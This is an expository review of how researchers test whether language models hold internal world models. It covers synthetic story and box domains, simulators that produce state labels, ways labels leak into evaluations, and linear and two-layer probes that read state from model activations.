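# Testing language models for internal world models in controlled text domains

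## What an internal world model is, and why it is tested in controlled text

An internal world model is a representation inside a language model that corresponds to the situation a text describes, changes when events in the text change that situation, and plays a part in the model's predictions. Researchers disagree about how far language models have such representations. They often look for them in small artificial domains, because there they can work out the true situation after every sentence. Here is a text of that kind:

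> A chest in the hall holds a key and nothing else. Nadia takes the key and walks to the garden. Tom opens the chest.

The chest is now empty and the key is in the garden, though no sentence states either fact. Suppose the next words are "Inside he finds". A good next-word predictor should give "nothing" a high probability, even though a key is the only thing the text has described in the chest. To do this reliably, the predictor needs to track, in some form, what the chest held, how taking the key changes its contents, and that walking moves the key but not the chest.

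Older models often failed at this. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), a recorded lecture, describes a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued Penny's speech with "He will get a top." The continuation is on topic and involves the right people, but it makes no sense. Newer models get this example right.

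A world state is a complete specification of the facts of a domain at one moment, such as where Nadia, Tom and the key are and what the chest holds. An update rule is a function that gives each world state from the previous one and the latest event in the text, written $s_t = U(s_{t-1}, e_t)$. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) uses stories about four people, three objects and six rooms. In these stories, an object's location $O_t$ is the location of whoever holds it after sentence $t$, or $O_{t-1}$ if nobody does. If Mary is holding a football and the next sentence says only that she went into the garden, the rule gives the garden as the football's new location.

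### Tokens, layers and activations

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the units that text is split into, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. In a synthetic language, which is an artificial language generated by a program, a token can be a single game move. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward step processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector at that position. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position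 into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define its layers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Activations are the vectors the network computes as it processes a text, one for each layer and token position. Each vector has between 2,560 and 5,120 numbers in the Qwen3 models that *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) examines most closely. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, so if the network represents where Nadia's key is, it does so in the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers may gradually build a model of the world while several layers use it.

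Training does not require the model to have a variable called "chest contents", and nobody labels the numbers. To read them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to predict the world state from the activations of a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. A probe for the key story might take the vector at the full stop after the second sentence and return "chest: empty".

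### Surface statistics or a model of the process

Good continuations alone do not show that a language model has an internal world model for a probe to find. Kenneth Li's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, sets out two rival explanations for them. One is that the network memorises a great many correlations among words, called surface statistics, without modelling whatever produced the text. It would then rate "nothing" as likely after "Inside he finds" because stories containing "takes" and "chest" often continue that way. The other is that training on prediction leads the network to build a model of the process that produces the text.

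Li's essay cites Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) as a sceptical view, though their argument is about meaning. They separate form, the observable marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. They argue that a system trained only on form has no signal from which to learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It can pass for that speaker in small talk, but it fails when the other, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. They argue that more data would not help. They also argue that a network trained on Java code, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs,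 could not learn from the code alone how to execute a program.

Much of this argument would still hold if a network were found to keep track of a chest in a story, since that does not tie the word "chest" to real chests. But Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response, because people keep saying new things. A network that computed the state of a new story from its events would not need such a list, and researchers can look inside a network to see whether it does this. The Java example comes closest to what they test, because a network that has seen only lists of game moves but represents the board after each move is doing something rather like executing a program.

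Andreas argues the other side. A story comes from a real or invented world that passes through a series of states, and the rules for what can happen next are rules of physics or social life rather than of language. A good way to predict the text, and perhaps the only really reliable one, is to infer which states fit the words so far, work out what would happen next, and describe it. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes a strong version of this view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that text is a projection of the world and that a network that learns to predict it learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. Mitchell also reports a 2022 survey in which natural language processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

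Measurements now support the case for surface statistics. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors to repeat published analyses in which probes read the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from a language model's activations. A static vector records which other words a word tends to appear near, and it is the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. These averages explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variance in death years, compared with 87% and 78% for the language model Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which already distinguish one Paris or Henry from another, reached about 80% on both. Most of the language model's remaining lead came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which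 richer word associations could also do.

That is a serious problem for claims about maps and timelines inside language models, but less of one for the key story, because averaging discards word order, which can determine the state. For example, "Nadia puts the key in the chest. Nadia takes the key from the chest" leaves the chest empty, but reversing the two sentences leaves the key inside. Barenholtz also says the comparison does not apply to evidence from interventions, in which researchers change the activations during a run and watch the output.

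A network could also combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. Li and colleagues think many networks may do this, and Andreas expects a similar mix.

### Criteria for a world model

Part of the quarrel is over the phrase itself, and Li and colleagues wrote their note to give it a testable meaning. Let $w$ be the state of the world and $\alpha(w)$ the text that comes out of it. Cut the network at some layer and call everything before the cut $f_1$, so that $f_1(\alpha(w))$ stands for the activations at that layer. These activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi$, such that

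$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In the key story, $\varphi$ is the description "what is in the chest", taken from the world, and $g$ is a probe that gets the same answer from the activations. The equality only has to hold to a good approximation. Both functions must be simple, or the definition would be trivial. If $g$ could be any function, it could recover the text from the activations and compute who has the key from that. Its success would then show only that the network had preserved the information.

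They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can get the same answer directly from the input. In 2025 they doubted that the published findings on geography met this condition, because word co-occurrence already contains a rough map of the world. Barenholtz's comparison largely supports that doubt. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function can read it off the output. A network whose task is to report the contents of the chest has to represent them, so that representation does not count as emergent.

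Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the review's sentiment. When the researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. The neuron determines the tone of the output but not the next character. Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" if it determines the whole output, and they expect to find one only in synthetic tasks.

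This definition is deliberately weak in that it requires the network only to represent the present state, not to work out what an action would do to it. A representation that also changes according to the update rule meets a higher standard. Correct behaviour is not enough to satisfy the definition, however. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in calling that a model of the game.

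Elsewhere, "world model" often means something that behaves like a simulator. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, a world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this idea to text. Its "language world model" takes the history of an interaction and an agent's action, such as a terminal command, and generates the text the environment would return. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes systems that plan by having a language model predict, in words, what each possible step would lead to. Such a system can be very accurate even if no one knows what its activations represent, and if its output spells out the state, an internal copy of that state would fail the test for emergence. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats all language models as a special case of world models, though it too places the model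 of the world in the activations rather than the tokens.

Andreas prefers to ask how many kinds of questions a world model can answer, rather than whether it counts as a world model. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, also shows when the planets will next line up. Only a full simulation can show what would happen if Jupiter and Mars changed places. In 2024, Andreas placed language models somewhere between the map and the orrery.

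### Whether the state is readable, used and complete

Experiments on internal world models address three questions. Can a probe read the state from the activations? Does the model use what the probe reads? Is the state complete and internally consistent? For the same model, the answer is often yes to one question and no to another.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, explain why recovering a state from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model represents it. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The result also depends on the decoder. Liu's linear probe located objects correctly 42.0% of the time from the activations of the model Qwen2.5-7B. Another decoder reached 99.6% from the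 same activations, but it read them for the whole story in both directions, learned from labels for people and holders, and had the rule for carried objects built in. Since the language model was the same, the gap comes from the decoders and their labels.

Li's essay in The Gradient uses a parable to show how to test whether a language model uses its internal world model. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their moves in the board game Othello and starts calling legal moves itself. Someone finds birdseed on the windowsill arranged in the pattern of the current board, which suggests that the crow uses the seeds to choose its moves. Someone then rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only on the altered board, which settles the question. Intervening on a model's activations follows the same logic.

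A model sometimes represents the structure of a world but fails to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave arbitrary words to the cells of a grid and showed models a random walk between neighbouring cells. The models' activations came to reflect the layout of the grid. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as "two cells down", and asked for its result on a new word. Models with public weights scored only about 40% on a four-by-four grid, but some passed 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* for a context if it plays no causal role in the response, even when a probe can decode it.

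Matsutani and colleagues then got the models to use the grid by putting solved examples before the question, each with its own assignment of words to cells. Accuracy rose while the probe's score stayed nearly flat. The representation had moved to different directions in the activations, and erasing it now did more damage, relative to erasing random directions, than it had without the examples. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes what a probe can decode from what the model uses, in a much simpler language of nested brackets.

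Completeness is harder to achieve than high average accuracy. One of Liu's decoders got 98.1% of object locations right when scored sentence by sentence, but it got every object right from beginning to end in only 82.8% of stories. Coherence can fail even when an intervention works. Andreas describes an edit to the activations for "Sundar Pichai" that made a model write about him as an Apple executive but left its representation of Google unchanged, so the model would still name Pichai as Google's chief executive. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan did far worse once researchers blocked 1% of the streets, and interprets this as a sign that the model relied on disconnected rules of thumb instead of one consistent map.

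### What controlled text makes possible, and what it costs

A controlled domain is text that researchers generate or restrict so that they know the true state of the world it describes after every event. It may be a synthetic language or constrained English, which uses a fixed set of objects, relations and sentence forms so that a program can compute what each sentence means. Nobody can write down the complete world state after each sentence of a novel or news report. Liu's simulator, however, labelled every object after every sentence, including objects the sentence didn't mention, and produced 168,648 labels for the test stories alone. In the original dataset's task on objects' current locations, the simulator's labels matched all 11,000 answers.

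Because the update rule is explicit, researchers can check separately whether a decoded fact changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. They can generate as many new stories as they need, which makes memorised answers less useful. They can also write pairs of stories with the same words but different outcomes, like the two orders of putting and taking the key, to distinguish the state from the word associations that Barenholtz measured. The greatest advantage is in counterfactual tests, where a researcher changes one fact in the activations and can compute exactly which outputs should change. In the Othello experiments, this worked even for boards that no sequence of moves can produce.

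The drawback of controlled text is that it is far from ordinary language. Bender and Koller say that bAbI, the collection of artificial stories that Liu uses, can help a field get started but gives no reason to think its language resembles real language. A network trained only on game moves also has a single process to model, while one trained on the internet has to deal with countless processes at once, most of which nobody could specify. Researchers also decide in advance which facts make up the state, and a network may divide up its domain differently. Li and colleagues partly allow for these problems with the idea of a *local* world model, which holds only for a certain subset of situations. They suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

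## Building a text domain whose state is known

To build a controlled domain, researchers write a program that tracks the state of a small world. The program picks an event, works out how it changes the state, and then generates a sentence describing the event.

### The procedure, worked through on three objects

Suppose the world consists of a book, a cup and a key, each of which is in one of four boxes or absent. Their locations are the state variables. We write 0 for absent and 1 to 4 for the boxes, so (1, 2, 0) means that the book is in box 1, the cup is in box 2 and the key is absent. Because objects can share a box, each variable can take any of its five values regardless of the other two, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states.

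Next comes the update rule, in the form of a simulator. Each type of event has a condition and an effect:

- PUT(object, a) requires the object to be absent and places it in box a.
- REMOVE(object, a) requires the object to be in box a and makes it absent.
- MOVE(object, a, b) requires the object to be in box a and places it in a different box, b.

Each valid event changes exactly one of the three objects. An absent object allows four events, one PUT for each box, and an object in a box also allows four, one REMOVE and three MOVEs. Every state therefore has 12 valid events, out of the 60 that the notation can express.

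Templates turn the events into English. To sample a history, the program draws a starting state, picks one of the 12 valid events at random, writes the sentence, updates the state and repeats. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, also sample only valid operations for their dataset, a larger relative of this example with seven boxes. After each event, the program stores the new state as the label for the end of that sentence. Here is a history of five events:

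| Step | Event | Sentence | Book | Cup | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | Box 1 contains the book, box 2 contains the cup, and boxes 3 and 4 are empty. | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | PUT(key, 1) | Put the key into box 1. | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | MOVE(book, 1, 3) | Move the book from box 1 to box 3. | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | REMOVE(cup, 2) | Remove the cup from box 2. | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | MOVE(key, 1, 3) | Move the key from box 1 to box 3. | 3 | 0 | 3 |
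| 5 | PUT(cup, 1) | Put the cup into box 1. | 3 | 1 | 3 |

At the end, box 3 holds the book and the key, although no sentence mentions the two together.

Researchers can change the wording of a text domain without changing its simulator. The game generator in *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) can present the same game in a "house" style, with a tiny grape and a dusty bench, or in a "basic" style, where the grape is "snack3" and the bench is "stand0". In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) released their bAbI stories in English, in Hindi and in a version with shuffled English words that no person can read. A system that learns only from the stories should do about equally well on all three. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, gives random names to the predicates of a world of boxes and keys for a similar purpose.

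Researchers then split the histories into training and test sets. If they train the language model themselves, they need to keep the test histories out of the training data for both the model and the probe. All sentences from one history should go in the same set, because the state changes little from one sentence to the next. Liu removed bAbI stories with identical event sequences, then split the rest by story into 2,800 for training, 400 for validation and 1,200 for testing.

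Before training a probe, researchers check that the model can do the task. For the history above, they could add "Box 3 contains" and see whether the model names the book and the key. Kim and Schuster ask about every box after every operation, and accept an answer only if it lists exactly the objects in the box, in any order. A model can score low just because it answers in the wrong format or leaves out some boxes. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports that smaller models often did this. But if a model cannot do the task, a probe's failure to find the state is little evidence about models that can. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore used CodeLlama-13B mainly for single operations and the larger Llama-3.1-70B for problems with several.

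Every score also needs a baseline. Each sentence in the example changes exactly one of three objects, so someone who knew the previous state and always guessed "nothing changed" would get 67% of the objects right without reading the sentence. That guess would score 0% on state exact match, the share of cases in which every fact is correct, because it would always get one object wrong.

Repeating the starting state is a weaker strategy, and it gets worse as the history goes on. At each event an object keeps its value with probability 2/3 and takes each of the other four values with probability 1/12. The probability that it has its starting value after $n$ events is therefore

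$$p_n = \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}\left(\tfrac{7}{12}\right)^n,$$

which is 67% after one event, 36% after three and 25% after five. It approaches 20%, the score of a random guess.

### Choices that shape the experiment

Researchers can train a small model from scratch on the domain or probe a pretrained one. Training from scratch lets them know exactly what is in the training data and watch a representation develop. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on 500,000 random programs for a robot in a grid world, and by the end of training it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications. However, such a model may have little in common with the ones people use. A pretrained model avoids this problem but brings associations from its pretraining data. Kim and Schuster point out that it may already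 have learned that eggs often end up in a bowl, so they recommend testing states that don't follow patterns likely to be in that data. A domain with a book, a cup and a key in numbered boxes meets this condition fairly well.

A middle way is to take a pretrained model and train it further on text from the domain. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did this with BART and T5 in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They repeated the measurements without the pretraining or without the further training to see how much each contributed.

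Histories can be random or purposeful. Random histories cover the states evenly and contain no plan for a model to pick up on. Purposeful histories are closer to the stories people write, where somebody fetches a key because a chest is locked, but they leave many states unvisited and let a model predict the next sentence by guessing the character's goal. Many datasets mix the two. In bAbI, a character may follow a rule such as looking for food when hungry, while characters without such a rule take random valid actions. Li, Nye and Andreas used transcripts of TextWorld games from one perfect player and two others that mixed perfect moves with random ones.

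The text can describe the starting state fully or only in part. A full description leaves only one possible state at each step, so the simulator's labels are exact. If the example began with just "The book is in box 1", 25 states would be possible. A later sentence, "Move the key from box 2 to box 3", would then also imply that the key had been in box 2, since the move is valid only if it was there. The designer has to decide how to label such cases.

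Liu's simulator uses rules to track which locations are known. Locations start as "unknown", and when a character picks up an object whose location is known, the character's location becomes known too. In TextWorld, where players see one room at a time, Li, Nye and Andreas labelled each fact true, false or unknown. A model trained on many transcripts may be able to predict what an unvisited room contains, so they could not mark everything out of sight as unknown. Instead, they trained another neural network to predict the facts from the transcript, and used "unknown" where its confidence was low. This is reasonable, but it makes some labels depend on a network's predictions as well as on the simulator.

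Finally, the text may or may not describe states after the initial one. Sentences such as "Box 3 contains the book and the key" train the model to report the state and make the task easy to check. They also make a successful probe less surprising, because the model has to represent what it is about to write. In Jin and Rinard's robot programs, the training text shows the grid before and after each program but not the intermediate states, which the probe is used to recover.

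Training on next-word prediction can still reward a model for tracking the state when the text contains only events, provided that all the events are valid. In the box example, all 125 states are equally common in the long run. A predictor that doesn't use the state can do no better than treat all 60 events as equally likely, for a loss of $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits per event. A predictor given the state has only 12 events to choose from, for a loss of $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits. Using the state therefore lowers the loss by $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits per event, although only the first sentence of the text gives it. If the program drew from all 60 events and wrote them all down, but the invalid ones had no effect, the difference would be zero, and training would not reward tracking the boxes.

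### How labels leak

A model can get the right answers by remembering sequences instead of computing states. In the example, there are 144 two-event histories from each starting state, or 18,000 in all. A training set of a few hundred thousand histories would contain nearly all of them as openings, so a random split would leave almost no new two-event histories to test. With five events there are about 31 million histories, and most test histories will be new. A stricter test withholds a whole region of the domain. The Othello researchers, for example, excluded from training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Jin and Rinard also tested their model on programs shorter than any in its training set, which it could not have retrieved whole. Memorization is harder to rule out in pretrained models. Liu notes that nobody knows how much of bAbI was in the training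 data of the five models in that study. Even newly generated stories have a format that may have appeared in the models' training data.

A history that is not in the training set usually still ends in a state that is, because there are only 125 states and a modest training set contains all of them. A probe could therefore learn 125 separate patterns without learning to read the positions of the book, the cup and the key individually. To test for this, researchers can exclude from training every history in which, say, the book and the key are ever in box 3 together, which removes only five states. The training set still has histories with the book in box 3 and histories with the key in box 3, but the two are there together only in the test histories. Kim and Schuster take a related precaution with starting states. They count the objects in each box, which gives a signature such as 2111111,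 and make sure that no starting description in the evaluation set differs from one in the training set only in the names of the objects. Otherwise a model could reuse a training example and substitute the new names.

Li, Nye and Andreas used 79 game worlds for training and 9 different ones for development. But all of these worlds had the same room layout, so a model could learn a fact such as "the kitchen is east of the bedroom" once and never have to track it.

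Single sentences can also reveal too much. After "Move the key from box 1 to box 3", anyone knows where the key is without having read the rest of the text. In the long run, a guesser who saw only the last sentence would get that object right and one in five of the others, or 47% per object. A slightly better strategy, looking up the last sentence that mentions each object, gets every object right without working through the events in order, because every event names both the object and its destination.

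This is a weakness of the three-event language. One remedy is to add an event whose effect depends on the state. If the sentence after step 1 were "Move the contents of box 1 to box 3", the state would become (3, 2, 3), though the sentence names neither the book nor the key. Kim and Schuster include an operation like this in one version of their task. In another, they drop an adjective when the box's contents make clear which object is meant, so "the brain" may mean the big or the small one. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) makes every move implicit and leaves half the boxes empty, so that each item goes through more operations. Whether operations name their objects may affect what a model does internally as well as its score. Tang and colleagues suspect that models have less need to represent the changes step by step when the objects are named.

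A decoder can exploit the same weakness. Liu's decoder, which scored 98.1%, reads each sentence separately and then links its readings into a sequence. It scored 98.5% when given only the model's word embeddings for each sentence, before any layer had run. The sentences describe the events so plainly that the decoder could assemble the state without the model's layers.

When some labels are much more common than others, a high average score can hide poor results on the rare ones. The clearest case is Alchemy, a dataset of human-written instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in seven beakers. Li, Nye and Andreas reported that their probe got about 75% of the beakers right. But each instruction affects at most two beakers, and Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beaker states under test were the same as at the start. Another 24.9% were beakers that had been emptied,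 which can be inferred from a single sentence such as "Drain the fourth beaker". The probe scored 86.8% on these two groups together and 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of cases. The original 75% is therefore very weak evidence that the models tracked the beakers' states, though the result does not prove that they failed to, since the fault could lie in the setup.

Larger vocabularies can also inflate accuracy. Tang and colleagues use 100 possible objects and put at most three in a box, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right at least 97% of the time. They therefore also report accuracy on only the objects the text has mentioned. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* separates its results by the number of operations that affect the box being asked about, because a model can give the contents of an unaffected box by copying the starting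 description.

The skew may come from how the program samples events. Picking uniformly among the 12 valid events in the example leaves each object absent 20% of the time in the long run. The program could instead pick a verb first, giving equal chances to whichever of PUT, REMOVE and MOVE are possible, and then pick an event with that verb. Removals would then be more frequent, and each object would be absent 44% of the time. A guess of "absent" would score more than twice as well, even though the possible states, the possible events and the wording would be the same. Counting the labels before training on them would reveal this skew.

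Tokenisation causes subtler problems. The models that Li, Nye and Andreas used split "beaker" into "be" and "aker", and the starting description of each beaker takes up exactly eight tokens. This makes the right activations easy to find, but position alone then identifies the beaker. In the box example, a MOVE sentence is longer than a PUT or REMOVE sentence, so one can work out how many of the events were moves from the position of the final full stop. If "cup" were one token and another object's name were three, a probe that read a fixed position would sometimes land on a different part of the sentence. Researchers who train their own model can avoid most of this by assigning one token to each symbol, and those who use a pretrained model can choose names that its tokeniser keeps as single tokens.

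The wording can also affect which tokens the state can be decoded from. When Li, Nye and Andreas replaced the human-written Alchemy instructions with sentences from a template, they could decode a beaker's state from BART's representations of many more of the tokens in the beaker's description. A probe position that works for one version of a domain may therefore work poorly for another.

### Generators and the state each one exposes

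Few researchers need to write a simulator from scratch. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) finds that most text worlds store their objects in a tree, where each object's parent is whatever contains it, and have rules for how actions change the tree. Text world generators differ in what else they record and how easily researchers can access it.

The bAbI simulator tracks the location of every person and object, what people carry, properties such as size and colour, and states such as hunger. It stops characters from dropping things they do not have or walking to places not connected to their current location. The stories use a vocabulary of about 150 words and typically have four people, six places and three objects. The published files include answers to selected questions but omit the state after every sentence.

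TextWorld gives direct access to more of its state, which is a collection of logical facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge" and "the fridge is open." A player can open a container only if it is closed and in the same room as the player. Opening it replaces the fact that it is closed with the fact that it is open. According to TextWorld's documentation, the "facts" field returns everything that is true at the current step. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) uses TextWorld's GameMaker to lay out rooms and set facts by hand, including which key fits which lock. Players normally see only part of the state, but researchers can add to the descriptions until they cover all of it (Côté et al.).

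*ALFWorld* (2020) uses the TextWorld engine for household tasks and fills its text templates from the current facts, such as a mug being in a closed microwave. *ScienceWorld* (2022) has a richer state, with material, biological and mechanical properties for each object. An object's name can depend on its state, so frozen water may appear in the text as "ice". This makes the language more natural but also lets a single word reveal a state label.

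Other domains have to be rendered in English. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) describes MiniGrid, in which an agent moves around a two-dimensional grid and collects objects. The state consists of the grid's contents and the agent's position and direction. The survey also covers planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that specifies the conditions and effects of every action. These problems usually have small state spaces with nothing hidden, so they need little more than sentence templates to serve as simulators.

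Formal grammars have the simplest states. In a language of nested brackets, the state is the stack of brackets still open, and the top of the stack determines which closing bracket is allowed next. If a finite automaton generates the language, the state is the automaton's current node. Researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would do in these languages, but the strings do not describe a situation.

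Controlled natural languages can give researchers the meaning of each sentence without a list of templates, but they don't provide a rule for how each sentence changes the state of the world. Attempto Controlled English, which Norbert Fuchs and colleagues developed at the University of Zurich, is a subset of English with a fixed grammar, and its parser translates a text into first-order logic. From "A man opens a box", the parser produces a logical statement that a man, a box and an act of opening exist. Researchers still have to write a simulator to determine whether the box is open afterwards and whether it is still open three sentences later.

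## Training probes to read the state from activations

The simulator gives the true state after every sentence. Researchers train a probe to test whether a simple function can recover that state from the language model's activations at the same point. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because probes take measurements without affecting it. The paper studies image classifiers, but the method is the same for text.

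### One probe from start to finish

Take the earlier world of a book, a cup and a key in four boxes. Training a probe for the book's location takes four steps:

1. Freeze the language model and run it on a few thousand histories.
2. At the full stop that ends each event sentence, save the vector $h$ from one chosen layer.
3. Pair each vector with the simulator's label for the book, from 0 (absent) to 4.
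4. Fit the probe on the training histories, choose its settings on validation histories, and score it on test histories that it has never seen.

The standard choice is a linear probe:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with one row for each of the five locations, and $b$ is a list of five numbers. Each row gives its location a score $z_i$, a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the scores for "absent" and boxes 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0, 4 and 1, the probe gives box 3 a probability of 88%.

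Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct location. In this example the loss is 0.13 if the book is in box 3 and 3.1 if it is in box 1. Alain and Bengio note that this minimisation is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

A good score on the training histories means little, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on 4,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Data preparation must also not depend on the test histories. Barenholtz, for example, computes the scaling of the activations from the training portion only.

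### What each kind of probe can extract

A linear probe can read a fact that corresponds to a direction in the activations, but it cannot tell whether two separately stored facts match. Suppose there are two boxes, the activations encode the book's box and the key's box in separate directions, and the probe has to tell whether the two objects share a box. Its score is then a sum, $f(\text{book}) + g(\text{key})$, which should be high when the objects share a box and low when they don't. But the two same-box scores and the two different-box scores both add up to $f(1) + f(2) + g(1) + g(2)$, so no linear probe can score both same-box cases above both different-box cases.

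A two-layer probe can:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets one hidden unit respond only when both objects are in box 1, another only when both are in box 2, and so on. But the probe has then made the comparison itself, so its success does not show that the language model made it. The probe can also memorise far more, because with 4,096 activations and 256 hidden units it has about a million weights, compared with about 20,000 for the linear probe.

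For quantities, such as a robot's coordinates or the number of objects in a box, researchers often use ridge regression. It has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y.$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one example, and the matching row of $Y$ holds the correct values. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting. The predictions are weighted sums of activations, so ridge regression, like the linear classifier, can miss state that is encoded nonlinearly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also uses ridge regression for classification, with a 1 in $Y$ for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.

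Comparing a linear probe with a two-layer one shows whether the information is available in linear form. Gurnee and Tegmark made this comparison in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), whose experiments on places and dates Barenholtz later re-examined. A linear probe fitted by ridge regression to the activations of Llama-2-70B explained 91.1% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, and a two-layer probe explained 92.6%. For the dates of news headlines, the two-layer probe did slightly worse than the linear one, 73.9% against 74.6%. It had probably overfitted, since it can represent any function that the linear probe can.

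But even a linear probe can add structure that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still produce a map by learning each country's average latitude and adding up the results. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training data. The error on those countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put them in the right direction from other countries but in the wrong absolute position, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider weak evidence that the model represents more than which country a place is in.

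*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers favour simple probes because complex ones may infer things the network never computed. Others argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. But information is the wrong thing to measure here, since a powerful enough probe could recover the text and compute the state from that. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion quickly. A simple probe measures how much of the interpretation the network has already done.

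### Which token and which layer

In models such as Llama and Qwen, the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that token. The effect of an event therefore cannot appear before the words that describe it, so the full stop at the end of the sentence is a natural place to probe. Gurnee and Tegmark tried several changes to their prompts, and the only one that clearly improved the result was adding a full stop after each headline and probing there. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the vector at its full stop.

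A probe may also miss information that is stored at a different token. BART and T5, which Li, Nye and Andreas studied, process text in both directions, so an early word's vector can reflect later events. In their TextWorld games, a probe recovered the complete state 58.6% of the time from T5's vectors at the last mention of an object, and 51.5% of the time from those at the first mention. The probe did only slightly worse when it had to read one object's state from mentions of another. Location mattered much more in Alchemy, the dataset of coloured liquids in beakers. The best token was the colour word in the beaker's own starting description, and tokens from other beakers' descriptions were almost useless. But most of the beakers ended as they began, so the probe may largely have been reading the original colour.

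The best token to probe can also depend on what the model is about to do. Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B at the last word of "Box 1 contains the". Probes that predicted whether each object was in box 1 were nearly 90% accurate on the objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 50%. Probes that predicted which of the seven boxes held each object stayed below 30%. If they had trained only the second kind, they might have concluded that the model had barely tracked anything.

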